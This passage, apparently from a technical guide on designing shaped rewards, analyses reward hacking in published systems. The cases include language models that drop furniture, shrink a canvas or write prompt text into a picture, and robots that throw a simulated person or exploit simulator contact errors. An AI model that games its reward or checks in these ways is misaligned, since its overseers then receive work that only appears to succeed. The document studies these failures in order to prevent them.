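where $O$ is the total intersection area. The room starts with the 1 × 1 table on the 2 × 2 bed. Moving the table off earns 1, and a program that then stops has a perfect layout and a return of 1. A program that puts the table back pays nothing for doing so, and earns another 1 by taking it off again. In 100 moves it collects 50. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no limit on the number of moves, the return is about 50.3, exactly as for the robot that steps towards its goal and back.

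If the designer also penalizes increases, the reward for a move becomes $O_{\text{before}}-O_{\text{after}}$. Detours that add overlap and then remove it cancel out, as they do for a progress term based on changes in distance. Without discounting, the total is $O_0-O_T$, the starting overlap minus the final overlap, which amounts to a penalty on the finished layout, spread over the moves. This is a potential-based term, except that the potential $-O$ deliberately keeps its value at the end of the episode. Setting it to zero there, as is usual, would make the total $O_0$ for every policy, and a table left on the bed would go unpenalized. The discount factor has to be 1 for this to work properly. Otherwise the final overlap counts as $\gamma^T O_T$, and the program can reduce this penalty by wasting moves before it stops.

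### LayoutDSL and its factor for the number of items

LayoutDSL, a system by Lu and colleagues, penalizes only the worst overlapping pair and includes a direct countermeasure against leaving furniture out. Its generator, a language model with 4 billion parameters, receives the walls, doors and windows of a room and chooses the furniture and the size and position of each piece. The model writes each placement as a statement in a small formal language. The statement names a piece, its orientation, a wall or an earlier piece as an anchor, a type of alignment and a distance. A separate program converts the statements into coordinates.

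Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate about 9,000 existing room layouts. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it produced eight layouts for each of 1,000 rooms, and the algorithm made layouts that scored above the average of their group more likely. The reward was the plain average of five scores between 0 and 1:

- *Collision* is 1 minus the worst overlap, multiplied by the factor described below. Each pair has its own tolerance, and an overlap within the tolerance counts as zero.
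- *Out of bounds* is 1 if every piece stays within the room, give or take 1% of its area, and 0 otherwise.
- *Forbidden placement* is 1 if nothing stands in the space in front of a door and no tall cabinet stands in front of a window, and 0 otherwise.
- *Reachability* is 0 if furniture cuts the free floor into separate parts. Otherwise it is the average share of free space on the side from which people use each piece, multiplied by the same factor.
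- *Design logic* is 1 if the main furniture suits the type of room and a further rule holds, and 0 otherwise. In a bedroom, for example, the bed's orientation must not conflict with the door.

A layout that the program could not decode scored 0 overall. With $n$ for the number of items, the collision score is

$$r_{\text{collision}} = \left(1-\max_{i<j} o_{ij}\right)\cdot\min\left(\frac{n}{7},\,1\right).$$

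Lu and colleagues call the second factor an anti-hacking penalty. Without it, three well-separated items score 1.0, while seven items with a worst overlap of 0.1 score 0.9, so the nearly empty room gets the higher score. With the factor, the three items score 3/7, or 0.43, and the seven still score 0.9.

The factor penalizes leaving items out, but doing so can still raise the score. Dropping one of seven items lowers the maximum collision score to 6/7, so it improves that score only if it removes a worst overlap of more than 1/7, or about 0.14. The factor also appears in the reachability score, so the threshold for the two scores combined is roughly double, about 0.28 in a room with good access.

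Above seven items the factor has no effect, so a model that could furnish a large room with twelve items loses nothing by stopping at seven. In a small room that needs only five, the best possible collision score is 0.71, and adding two more items could raise it. The safest additions would be items that can't collide with furniture. The model's vocabulary includes murals, wall lamps and ceiling lamps, and $n$ counts every item in the layout, but only some items are checked for collisions. If wall decoration is exempt, as seems likely, three pieces of furniture and four murals score 1.0 on collision. None of the five scores measures size, so tiny items would count as much as large ones. Lu and colleagues report neither shortcut. Their training also penalised the model for moving away from the version trained by imitation, which probably helped to keep sizes and selections realistic.

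The pass-or-fail boundary score can also be exploited. Suppose a wardrobe in a room of seven items overlaps the bed by 0.5 and also cuts the floor in two. The collision score is 0.5, reachability is 0 and the boundary score is 1, for a total of 1.5. If the model pushes the wardrobe through the wall, collision rises to 1 and reachability to perhaps 0.9, while the boundary score falls to 0. The total is now 1.9, so the layout with the wardrobe through the wall scores higher. A legal position for the wardrobe would score about 2.9, but in a crowded room the model may not find one.

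### Did the model leave furniture out?

To see what the factor achieved, Lu and colleagues trained a version without it and compared the two on 60 real rooms.

| Average score on 60 rooms | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning without the factor | Reinforcement learning with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (includes the factor) | 0.715 | 0.778 | 0.967 |
| Reachability (includes the factor) | 0.576 | 0.737 | 0.958 |
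| Out of bounds | 0.667 | 0.933 | 0.867 |
| Forbidden placement | 0.716 | 0.783 | 0.733 |
| Design logic | 0.750 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| Mean of the five | 0.685 | 0.825 | 0.878 |

They conclude that without the factor the model tends to avoid violations by generating fewer objects. This is plausible, but only the two scores that contain the factor improved when it was added. A model trained to maximise a formula will usually score better on that formula than a model trained on a different one, even if its rooms are no better. The other three scores all fell, and their average was 0.822 with the factor and 0.872 without it.

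Counting the furniture in the generated layouts would settle the question, but the appendix gives counts only for the training data, where most rooms have between 5 and 12 items and the average is 7.67. So Lu and colleagues inferred the exploit from the scores rather than measuring it.

The scores limit how empty the rooms can have been, because a collision score can never exceed the factor it contains. If the evaluation used the formula as published, an average score of 0.778 means the factor averaged at least 0.778, or about 5.4 items per room (counting no room as having more than seven). The version trained without the factor therefore left out at most one or two items in a typical room of seven, so its rooms typically held much more than a bed. Real overlaps could also explain some or all of its lower score.

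The scores that fell give the conclusion some indirect support. A room fails the boundary test if any piece is outside, so each additional piece is another chance to fail. The same is true of forbidden placement, so fuller rooms would be expected to score lower on both tests. But the differences are only four rooms and three rooms out of 60, and chance could easily produce them.

### High collision scores from direct coordinates

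Lu and colleagues also trained a version that wrote coordinates directly, using the same data and rewards. It scored 0.980 on collision, slightly more than the main system's 0.967, but 0.383 on design logic, where the main system scored 0.867.

Reinforcement learning lowered the coordinate version's design logic score, even though that score was part of its reward. The model passed in 39 of the 60 rooms before training (0.650) and in 23 after. Meanwhile, its collision score rose from 0.633 to 0.980 and its reachability from 0.489 to 0.899. In a plain average, those two gains outweigh the loss almost three to one, and the mean rose from 0.647 to 0.749. Anyone who watched only the total or the collision score would have seen improvement, even though the model now failed on design logic in most rooms.

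This result was measured, unlike the missing furniture. The version with the formal language found a better policy under the same reward, so this is not quite an exploit of the collision term. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the language, which they consider better than raw numbers for reasoning about layouts. Because the scores were averaged, the model could give up one score to raise two others. A designer who considers a sensible choice of furniture essential could instead multiply the other scores by the score for that choice.

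All the comparisons in the paper are limited because they use the same five scores that were used to train LayoutDSL. Its mean of 0.878 is well above the 0.614 of Gemini 3.1, the best general-purpose language model tested, but Gemini had not been trained on these scores. A metric not used in training, such as ratings by people who would live in the rooms, would be a better measure of layout quality.

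### Ending the episode at the first overlap

OID-PPO, the furniture-placing agent of Yoon and colleagues, loses a flat 10 points if a piece touches an earlier one or crosses a wall, however large the overlap, and the episode ends. The number and sizes of the pieces are fixed, so the agent can't shrink them, and it can leave one out only by ending the episode with an illegal placement.

This penalty is large enough that even the worst legal episode scores better than an illegal first placement. A room has at most eight pieces, and a legal placement earns no less than −1, so the lowest total for a legal episode is −8. If the penalty were only 1, an agent that earned −0.5 per piece would score better by making an illegal first placement than by finishing an eight-piece room at −4.

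In simplified notation, with $D$ for the diagonal of the room, the six scores for legal placements are:

- *Pairing* averages $\left(1+\cos(\pi d/D)\right)\cdot k$ over pairs such as desk and chair, where $d$ is the distance between their centres and $k$ runs from 0 to 1 with how well they face each other, or face the same way if the pair calls for it.
- *Access* is 1 minus twice the average share of each piece's clearance space that other furniture blocks. Partners are exempt, so a chair doesn't count as blocking its desk.
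- *Visibility* is highest when the fronts of the furniture point away from the nearest wall.
- *Pathway* is 1 minus twice the average of a charge per piece. The charge is 1 if nobody can walk from the door to the piece and $e^{-(d_{\text{door}}/D)^2}$ if somebody can.
- *Balance* compares the furniture's centre of mass and its spread with those of an evenly filled room.
- *Alignment* rewards pieces that stand parallel or at right angles to the nearest wall and close to it.

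The penalty for overlap has to be strong because the pairing score measures the distance between centres, so it is highest when the chair stands exactly on top of the desk. The cosine reduces the gain from moving them closer at short range. In a room with a 6.4 m diagonal, moving the pair from 1 m apart to 0.5 m raises the distance part of the score only from 1.88 to 1.97.

The pathway score gives a reachable piece right at the door a penalty of 1, the same as a piece that nobody can reach. The term is meant to keep the doorway clear, but the penalty keeps falling as a reachable piece moves away from the door, all the way across the room. A less obvious side effect is that the term pulls all the furniture to the far end, while the balance score pulls it the other way.

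Yoon and colleagues report no exploits, but they removed terms one at a time and published the resulting layouts for a square room with six pieces. Without the access score, the wardrobe stood in front of the bookshelf. Without the pathway score, furniture blocked the entrance, although each piece was accessible on its own. Without the pairing score, the balance improved but the desk and chair were separated. These layouts illustrate faults that the remaining terms do not adequately penalize. They are single examples, and Yoon and colleagues do not report how often each fault occurred.

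A flat penalty of 10 has the same drawback everywhere that the area penalty has only inside the bed. An overlap of one centimetre gets the same penalty as a complete one, so the agent has to find legal placements by chance before it can learn to prefer them. Placing the largest pieces first, while the floor is still empty, makes these easier to find.

### Scoring any overlap as zero

*Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Lara, Milios and colleagues, 2026) applies an equally strict rule to whole apartments. Its 70-billion-parameter language model receives a list of rooms with their sizes and a diagram of which rooms connect, then outputs the coordinates of each room's corners. A plan in which any two rooms overlap scores 0. Any other valid plan scores the average of two terms, which measure how well its connections match the diagram and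 how close its total area is to the requested area.

These two terms prevent most of these exploits. A plan with a missing room cannot match the diagram, and a plan with shrunken rooms misses the total area. The generator can't push a room outside the apartment because the rooms themselves define its boundary. But the total area doesn't determine the size of each room. If the request is for a living room of 20 m² and a bedroom of 10 m², a plan with those sizes swapped still gets the full score.

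Lara and colleagues measured both the overlap and the unrewarded room sizes for apartments with five to eight rooms. With eight rooms, the hardest case, the share of plans with any overlap fell from 37% after imitation learning to 13% after reinforcement learning. The average error in the size of individual rooms rose from 8% to 10%, and it rose by one to three percentage points in the other three cases. A standard measure of how far the generated plans differ from real ones also got slightly worse in every case. These changes are small, and Lara and colleagues consider size accuracy preserved. But both measures got worse every time and the reward covered neither, so this is a mild but measured case of a model neglecting what isn't rewarded. Lara and colleagues don't describe any shortcut that looks deliberate.

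The overlap figures make the model look somewhat better than it is, because it produced ten plans for each request and the evaluation kept the one with the smallest overlap. With a single attempt, 26% of the eight-room plans had an overlap.

A rule that gives 0 to any plan with an overlap works only if the model already produces some plans without one. Lara and colleagues compared plans in groups of four. If half of all plans have an overlap, all four fail in one group out of 16, and the algorithm learns nothing from that group. If 90% have an overlap, it learns nothing from about two thirds of the groups. This kind of rule therefore almost requires imitation learning beforehand, whereas a graded penalty can also teach a model that starts out badly.

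Identical rewards can be a problem even without a strict rule. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to lay out presentation slides. In one version, another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the slides in groups of eight. In about 30% of the groups, all eight slides got the same grade, and the training had to discard those groups. When the scores were computed from the slides themselves, this happened in 0.14% of groups.

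### Slides that only look right to the formula

The main version of AeSlides had four such scores, for the shape of the slide, empty space, collisions and visual balance. The collision score covers text and images that overlap each other, stick out of their containers or run off the slide. It ignores overlaps that readers don't mind, such as watermarks and corner badges. Pan and colleagues tested this score against the judgement of people experienced in slide design. Given one slide these people had marked as having a collision and one they had not, the formula ranked the two correctly 79% of the time, so even a carefully tuned overlap formula differs from human judgement fairly often.

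Training with all four scores reduced the collision measure from 0.126 to 0.072, where lower is better. When Pan and colleagues trained on only the other three scores, without the collision score, the measure rose to 0.200, worse than before training. Fitting the same content into a fixed shape with little empty space presumably makes elements overlap. So a designer who rewards compactness needs an overlap penalty even if the untrained model rarely produces overlaps.

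Pan and colleagues report shortcuts for two of the other scores. To get the right shape, the model used formatting commands that force a minimum height or hide whatever doesn't fit, instead of choosing a suitable amount of content. To avoid empty space, it added textured backgrounds, because the formula treats an area as empty if its brightness hardly varies. Pan and colleagues don't say how often either shortcut occurred. They fixed the measurement by removing the formatting commands and background images, and blurring the slide slightly, before computing the scores. They preferred this to penalising the shortcuts because explicit penalties quickly led the model to abandon any design in which errors were likely.

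Pan and colleagues did measure a different kind of degenerate behaviour. Their training normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without it, the total reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89 and the collision measure fell to 0.041, the best result of any version. But the model now relied on a few conservative templates. Avoiding complicated layouts reduces collisions on a slide, just as leaving out furniture reduces them in a room. The entropy of the model's choices, which measures their variety, dropped from 0.099 to 0.072. The only evidence for the templates themselves is sample slides, because the diversity measure the team tried proved unreliable.

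People also rated the slides, which gives this work a held-out metric that the furniture systems lack. The average rating rose from 3.31 before training to 3.56 for the full method. GPT-5-mini graded the version that used it as the judge slightly higher than a simpler version trained on the computed scores (4.75 against 4.73), but people rated it lower (3.35 against 3.44). Pan and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, though the differences are small.

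### The tiny canvas and the shrinking file

Vector graphics are pictures stored as drawing instructions, and a model that writes them also has to arrange shapes. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce a given image in this format. The reward compared the drawn result with the original and included a term that favored short files.

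The comparison took its resolution from the *viewbox*, the part of the file that sets the size of the canvas, and the model wrote the viewbox itself. It learned to declare a canvas one unit wide. The software then drew a tiny picture and shrank the original to match, which removed nearly all detail from both and made them look alike. Shrinking a table to reduce the area of its overlap exploits the same flaw, because the score depends on a size that the generator controls. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed the problem by always drawing at the size of the original. A layout designer can similarly take sizes from a catalogue or from the user's request.

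The term for short files was

$$R_{\text{length}} = 1-\left(\frac{\max(0,\ L-L^*/2)}{L^*}\right)^2,$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's file and $L^*$ that of the reference file. A file as long as the reference scores 0.75 and one half as long scores 1, so the term pays the model to cut a file that was already right. Below half the length the score stays at 1, and nothing in the term tells the model to stop. In some runs the files became shorter and shorter until the output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues first tried a score of −1 for anything below half the reference length. They got more stable training by giving the term a weight of only 0.1 at the start and raising it gradually, once the model had learned to draw accurately.

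In a related task, the model had to draw a picture from a written description, and a program scored how well the picture matched the words. The model wrote the description into the picture as text. Rodriguez and colleagues responded by deleting text elements before scoring and adding a second judge. They describe the causes and fixes for all three exploits, but give no figures for how often each occurred or how much reward it gained.

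## Writing reward terms for a simulated robot with continuous actions

A layout program like the one above gets one score for a finished room, but a simulated robot gets a reward at every control step, often 20 to 50 times a second. At each step it sets a dozen or more joint commands, each to any value within its range. An advantage of 0.01 per step is hard to see in a plot of the reward, but over 20 seconds at 50 steps a second it adds up to 10. Training can find such advantages because it can adjust every command by very small amounts. A designer therefore has to check the value of each term very close to the target, at the joint limits, just past any threshold and wherever two bodies touch.

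### A robot that creeps when it should stand still

Walking robots usually learn to follow a commanded velocity. For a commanded speed $c$ and an actual speed $v$, a common reward is the Gaussian kernel

$$r = e^{-(v-c)^2/\sigma^2},$$

which is 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls smoothly towards 0 as the error grows. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. Designers like this shape because it is smooth and bounded, so a stumbling robot can't receive an enormous penalty. It is still in current use: *ContactMimic* (2026), which trains humanoids to handle objects, applies it to the position and orientation of the robot's body.

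Bora trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall and with 11 joints under the policy's control, on a kernel with σ = 0.5 m/s. Whenever the command was zero, the robot crept forward. The kernel explains this. With $c = 0$ and a small forward drift $v \ge 0$,

$$e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} \approx 1 - \frac{v^2}{\sigma^2},$$

so the loss grows with the square of the drift and is tiny at first. At 0.05 m/s the kernel still pays 0.99. At 0.2 m/s, or 12 metres a minute, it pays 0.85.

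Drifting also affects the rest of the return. Stepping slightly forward may be easier to balance than standing still, for example. Let $g(v)$ collect all such effects, so that the robot maximises

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v).$$

The kernel's slope at $v = 0$ is zero, so $f'(0) = g'(0)$. If drifting has any first-order benefit, meaning $g'(0) > 0$, then $f$ rises as the robot starts to move, and standing still is not the best policy. For a small benefit, the best speed is about $\sigma^2 g'(0)/2$. A benefit of 0.4 per m/s would produce a drift of 5 cm/s.

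Giving the kernel a larger weight reduces this drift but never removes it. Narrowing the kernel helps more, since the drift shrinks with σ², but it leaves the robot with almost nothing to learn from early in training. With σ = 0.1, a robot that is 0.5 m/s off its command receives only about $10^{-11}$ from the kernel.

Bora's solution was to subtract a penalty proportional to speed, $\lambda|v|$, only when the command is zero, since it would otherwise penalize walking. Just above $v = 0$, the slope of the total reward is then $g'(0) - \lambda$. If λ is larger than $g'(0)$, any small movement lowers the reward, and standing still becomes a local maximum. With λ = 1.5, Bora measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 m/s. The derivation predicts no drift, so this must come from something it leaves out, such as imperfect training or the natural sway of a balancing body. Bora doesn't report a measured speed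 for the earlier policy, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The robot arm's reward from the first section subtracts the distance to the goal rather than its square, so closing the last centimetre raises the reward as much as closing any other. But the penalty on the action is squared, so a small constant torque is barely penalized. A torque of 0.1 gets a hundredth of the penalty for a torque of 1.

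### Joints that the reward leaves out

This is the same humanoid whose waist sat at its 45° limit on every step. Its reward for rough terrain had no waist term, so only side effects determined the angle. Let $g(q)$ now stand for the total effect of the waist angle $q$ on the return. If $g$ increases across the whole allowed range, even slightly, the best angle is at the end of the range, and only the mechanical stop keeps the joint from turning further.

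A quadratic cost, $-\mu(q - q_0)^2$, pulls the joint back towards a neutral angle $q_0$. The best angle moves inside the range if

$$|g'| < 2\mu\,(q_{\max} - q_0).$$

The waist can turn 0.785 radians to either side, so if turning adds 0.5 to the reward per radian, μ must be greater than about 0.32 to keep the joint from settling at its limit. The joint still won't rest at neutral, because the penalty, like the kernel, has zero slope there. With μ = 1, it would settle 0.25 radians (14°) away.

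In the final version, Bora commanded a waist angle of up to 0.7 radians to either side, set to zero half the time, and rewarded the robot for matching it. When commanded to 34°, the robot then held its waist between 28° and 36°. The reward is again a Gaussian kernel, with a width of 0.2 radians, and it still gives 0.76 for an error of 6°.

The twisted policy's higher logged reward says little about which policy is better, because the corrected policy's reward also included a penalty covering the waist, and an added penalty can only lower the total. Its lower fall rate (2.8% against 5.3%) is more informative, and may mean that twisting made the robot steadier. If so, the policy had optimized the reward well, and the mistake was leaving out a term for keeping the torso facing forward. These results come from one author, one simulated robot and one training seed, and differences of this size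 could easily change in a second run.

A study of a robot arm gives better-replicated evidence of the same kind of fault. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained a simulated arm with seven joints to bring its hand to a target pose and hold it there, using five seeds. Six numbers fix a hand's position and orientation, so the seven joints can move together in one way that leaves the hand still. When the reward covered only the hand, the arm reached the pose but its joints kept drifting in this way. They were slow enough to count as still on 8.8% of time steps, against 75.9% when the reward also specified a target angle for every joint. Adding a penalty on squared joint speed to the hand-only reward, with a weight of only 0.001, raised the share from 8.8% to 77.5%.

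Larger weights on the speed penalty hurt performance. With the reward that specified every joint, the arm could hold its target for 14.9 seconds with no speed penalty, but for only 1.5 seconds at the largest weight tested. Zhang, Wang and Gao attribute this to rare fast movements, whose squared speeds produce penalties large enough to distort the learner's estimates of future reward. Capping the squared speed restored much of the performance.

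They conclude that a stabilizing robot needs no speed penalty if the reward specifies a target position for every joint that matters. Bora's humanoid did need one, but its reward specified a target velocity and no target position. An arm that leaves its target position keeps losing reward until it returns, whereas a humanoid that has drifted three metres loses no further reward for being out of place.

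Hitting a joint limit even briefly can matter on real hardware. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that earlier policies for a four-legged robot hit joint limits for a single time step, until a large penalty weight stopped this. The reward also penalizes thigh or calf contact with the ground, because the robot scraped its calves when walking backwards under earlier policies.

### Thresholds in a brick-stacking reward

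The example of the arm that flipped a Lego brick comes from an early attempt to write a staged reward for continuous control. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds to pick up one brick and put it on another. The policy set the velocities of six arm joints and three fingers. The reward was 0.125 when the fingers were near the first brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked. Two smooth terms rewarded progress between these stages. One rose to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and the other rose from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on top of the second.

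The arm learned the full task only when the reward included the smooth terms. With a reward for success alone, it never learned the full task. When rewards for reaching and grasping were added, it learned to grasp but got no further.

The 3 cm threshold was based on the assumption that the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. In one version, the code measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm could raise that point by flipping the brick over. Measuring the brick's lowest point would have prevented this exploit, since part of a flipped brick still touches the table.

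In another version, the arm picked up the brick and never stacked it. Popov and colleagues explain that the agent stopped receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. Suppose the agent receives the reward for its current state at every step. Holding the brick right above its place then gives close to 0.5 per step. Letting go gives 1 per step if the brick lands properly and little or nothing if it falls off. Ignoring the pause in between and the chance to pick the brick up again, letting go is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. Early in training, most attempts fail, so the agent learns to hold on, even though a skilled stacker would receive more reward than an arm that only holds the brick. If holding gave at most 0.3 per step, the agent would need to succeed only 30% of the time before letting go was worthwhile.

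A third fault was a grip that earned the grasping reward but was unsuitable for stacking. Popov and colleagues show all three faults in a video but do not report how often each occurred.

Continuous actions also let a policy stay just past a threshold. *ContactMimic* counts a touch as contact when the force passes 1 newton, roughly the weight of an apple. A robot that brushes an object with 1.1 newtons of force scores as well on that term as one that holds it firmly. If firmness matters, the reward needs another term to measure it.

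### A care robot that threw the person

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026, *Into My Arms*) trained a simulated humanoid robot, AIREC, to lift a person from a bed and put them in a wheelchair. AIREC has 35 controllable joints. The simulated person has 15 joints, is 155 cm tall and weighs between 11 and 33 kg. They also tested a longer transfer with an obstacle in the way, and a task in which the robot had to carry a large ball to a raised box.

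The baseline used a conventional reward for bringing the hands to the object and the object to the goal. The full method changed both the reward and the robot's observations. Each version had five training runs on each task.

| Task | Baseline reward | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Pushed the ball behind itself with one hand in all five runs, never lifting it | Hugged the ball with both arms and carried it to the box |
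| Person, near chair | Used a different strategy in every run, typically throwing the person, dropping them into the other hand, or lifting them by one thigh or the head | Carried the person in the same style in every run |
| Person, far chair | Run 1: carried the person upside down by the ankles. Runs 2 and 4: launched the person overhead and behind. Run 3: came closer, but flipped the person through 360°. Run 5: succeeded | Carried the person in the same style in every run |

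The baseline rewarded the hands for being close to the person, but its transport reward measured only the person's distance from the chair. Throwing the person could earn that reward just as well as carrying them carefully, and the runs settled on very different methods. One run in five succeeded, so a designer who trained a single policy might have seen the good run and concluded that the reward was fine.

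The full method has three parts. First, Miller and colleagues marked eight points on the robot, including its chest, arms and hands, and matched each to a point on the object. The policy observes the distance between each pair and earns more reward as the distances shrink. For the person, the robot's hands are matched to the left shoulder and left thigh, and its arms to the right shoulder and right thigh. The reward for a distance $d$ is $1 - \tanh(d/k)$, which, unlike a Gaussian kernel, is steepest at the target. To keep the reward from vanishing far from the target, they choose $k$ so that the reward at the starting distance is 0.05, which makes $k$ about 0.55 times that distance.

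The second part is a gate. It multiplies the reward for moving the object by

$$\sigma_{\text{gate}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d - d_0)/k}},$$

where $d$ is now the largest distance among a chosen set of matched points and $d_0$ is the distance at which the gate is half open. Here $k$ sets how sharply the gate closes. For the person, the set covers the hands and lower arms, and $d_0$ is 0.3 m. With $k$ = 5 cm, say, the gate would let through 88% of the transport reward at a distance of 20 cm, 12% at 40 cm and 0.2% at 60 cm. A thrown person is soon metres away, so the flight earns almost nothing. Carrying by the ankles fails too, because the hands are then far from the shoulder and thigh. Using the largest distance matters here, since with an average, three well-placed limbs could make up for one that had let go.

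The third part is a rough path for the object to follow, such as one that takes the ball over the side of the box. Like the other guidance terms, rewards for following the path make up only about 5 to 10% of the total return. In the near transfer, the policy followed the path closely at first, then later departed from it and still succeeded.

Only the ball task shows what the gate does on its own. With the matched points but no gate, the robot hugged the ball, lifted it and threw it. With the gate, it kept hold of the ball and carried it, but ran into the side of the box until the path was added. In the two tasks with a person, the baseline lacked all three parts, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the gate.

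The gate also applies only to the transport reward. The robot still gets the final placement reward whenever the person ends up in the chair, so a perfectly aimed throw would lose only the transport reward. Miller and colleagues say that the gate prevents training from settling early on throwing and similar strategies, which is a weaker claim than saying that throwing earns no reward. A robot that swung the person around violently while holding them close would still pass the gate, so speed or force on the body needs its own reward term if it matters.

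*Humanoid Horizon* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher gate for a humanoid that carries several objects in turn. If the robot displaces the object it has just put down, its reward drops to zero for the rest of the episode. This deters the robot only if it would otherwise have earned a positive reward. If the reward were made of penalties, like the arm's distance terms, the robot would gain by knocking the object over, because zero is higher than a negative reward. The gate also checks only the most recently placed object, so the robot loses nothing if it moves the first object while carrying the third.

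### Why potential-based shaping would not stop the throwing

Rewarding the change in the person's distance from the chair would not by itself prevent the throwing. The person ends up in the same place whether the robot throws or carries them there, so both routes earn the same shaping reward, and the task reward decides which is best.

The task reward may well favour the throw. Suppose a throw takes 1 second and a careful transfer takes 6. AIREC's policy acts 30 times a second with γ = 0.99. Discounting therefore reduces a bonus on arrival to 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of its original value after the throw and to 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 16%, after the transfer. Even a throw that landed properly one time in four would have a slightly higher expected return than a transfer that always succeeded.

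A designer could also build the gate into the potential, so that Φ is high only when the person is near the chair and in the robot's arms. This might lead the robot to discover carrying first, but it could not change which policy is best. A learner that later discovered accurate throwing would earn more reward by switching to it.

### Racing to the goal and pushing the object aside

Miller and colleagues describe two further exploits in an appendix, again without figures. In the first, they rewarded precise placement at every time step, and the robot rushed to the goal to collect this reward for longer, placing the object less precisely. For example, in a 10-second episode, a robot that arrives after 3 seconds and scores 0.8 for precision collects 168 in total (0.8 on each of 210 steps), while one that takes 6 seconds and scores 0.95 collects 114 (0.95 on each of 120 steps).

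They fixed this by rewarding the change in the score, $r_t = u_t - u_{t-1}$. If the score starts near zero, the two robots now get total rewards of about 0.8 and 0.95, with the careful one getting more. This holds exactly only without discounting. At γ = 0.99, an early gain still counts for more than a late one, so the new term no longer rewards time spent at the goal but still leaves some reason to hurry.

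The other exploit occurs after placement, when the robot earns a reward for returning to its resting posture. Miller and colleagues warn that a robot can collect this reward by pushing the object aside as it retreats. They therefore multiply the reset reward by a second gate, which closes as the object moves away from its goal. A potential-style reward would not have been enough here, because the robot would earn the same amount for returning to its posture wherever the object ended up.

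### Contact forces that exist only in the simulator

Rigid bodies should not overlap, so a physics engine pushes them apart when it detects an overlap. If it does this very quickly, even a tiny overlap sends them apart at high speed. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a widely used test where a robot puts a can in a basket. The engine, PhysX, sometimes reported an overlap of about 21.5 mm between the can and the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching. It removed the whole overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which corresponds to a speed of 5.4 m/s. In one recording, the can went from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it.

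Zhou and colleagues then placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, without a robot. PhysX threw it out in 91% of them. Another engine, MuJoCo, threw it out in 5%, because by default it removes overlaps over several steps. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 0.1 m/s stopped the throws, but a limit of 1 m/s still left 65%.

The test's hand-written demonstrations failed in the same way, so none of this was a learned exploit, but it shows what an agent could find. A reward for moving an object towards a distant goal would increase if the object were ejected in the right direction, and with continuous actions an agent can repeat the exact position that triggers the ejection. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists overlapping bodies, false impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide among the errors that policies can learn to exploit. Which of these errors an agent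 can find depends on settings such as the time step and collision shapes.

There is some direct evidence that policies learn to exploit overlaps. *Midas* (2022) trained the same algorithm to insert a peg into a hole in two simulators, Bullet and one that prevents all intersections. The policy trained in the second simulator produced no intersections. In Bullet, the peg visibly passed through the container in many of the successful insertions, and 95% of the offsets measured in 200 tests were large enough to indicate an intersection. *IndustReal* (2023) dealt with a similar problem in simulated assembly by discarding any training episode in which parts overlapped by more than 1 mm and weighting the others by the depth of their overlap. This reduced overlaps and made the policy better at the task.

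Some of AIREC's policies exploited a simpler error. The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so they could push hard against it to help place the person, which would have tipped over a real chair. Miller and colleagues enlarged the simulated chair's collision shape so that the robot kept clear of the real one. The physical robot later moved a 15 kg mannequin from bed to wheelchair by replaying simulated motions at a third of their speed, although some attempts failed.

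A penalty on contact force is a natural safeguard, but it should use the largest force since the last action. AIREC's physics runs at 120 steps a second and its policy at 30, so a reward that checked forces only once per action would miss three of every four physics steps, and an impact can begin and end within those three.

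## Weighing the terms and testing the sum before training

The weights in a shaped reward determine how much of one thing the agent will give up to get more of another. Suppose a layout program earns 1 for each item it places and loses $w$ times the share of the item that overlaps other furniture. The last item is a bookcase, and in the best spot the program has found, 30% of it overlaps the bed. With $w$ = 2, placing the bookcase there earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the program places it despite the overlap. With $w$ = 4, the same placement loses 0.2, so leaving the bookcase out scores better. The two choices score equally at $w$ = 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

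A free spot earns 1 under any positive weight, which beats both alternatives. If the program can't find a free spot, the weight only determines whether it puts the bookcase on the bed or leaves it out. Raising the weight won't help the program search better. A designer who cannot accept any overlap can replace the penalty with a hard constraint. Otherwise, the designer has to decide the most overlap that is still better than leaving the item out. If that limit is 5%, the weight should be 20.

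### Weights in comparable units

The effect of a weight depends on the units and range of its term. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examines 10 of them in detail. One is the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. Its reward function adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 2 for moving entirely into the opposite lane. For a collision, it subtracts 0.00002 times the damage, which ranges from 0 to 1 according to Knox and colleagues. The penalty for moving entirely into the wrong lane is therefore 100,000 times the penalty for wrecking the car, and a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress is enough to offset the collision penalty.

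Terms can also overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, which counts damage to the car twice. They suggest expressing every term in money, which would let a designer add the terms without weights. Published prices exist even for a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation valued at $11.6 million in 2020. Nobody publishes such prices for furniture layouts, but a designer can estimate how many placed items each of the other terms is worth.

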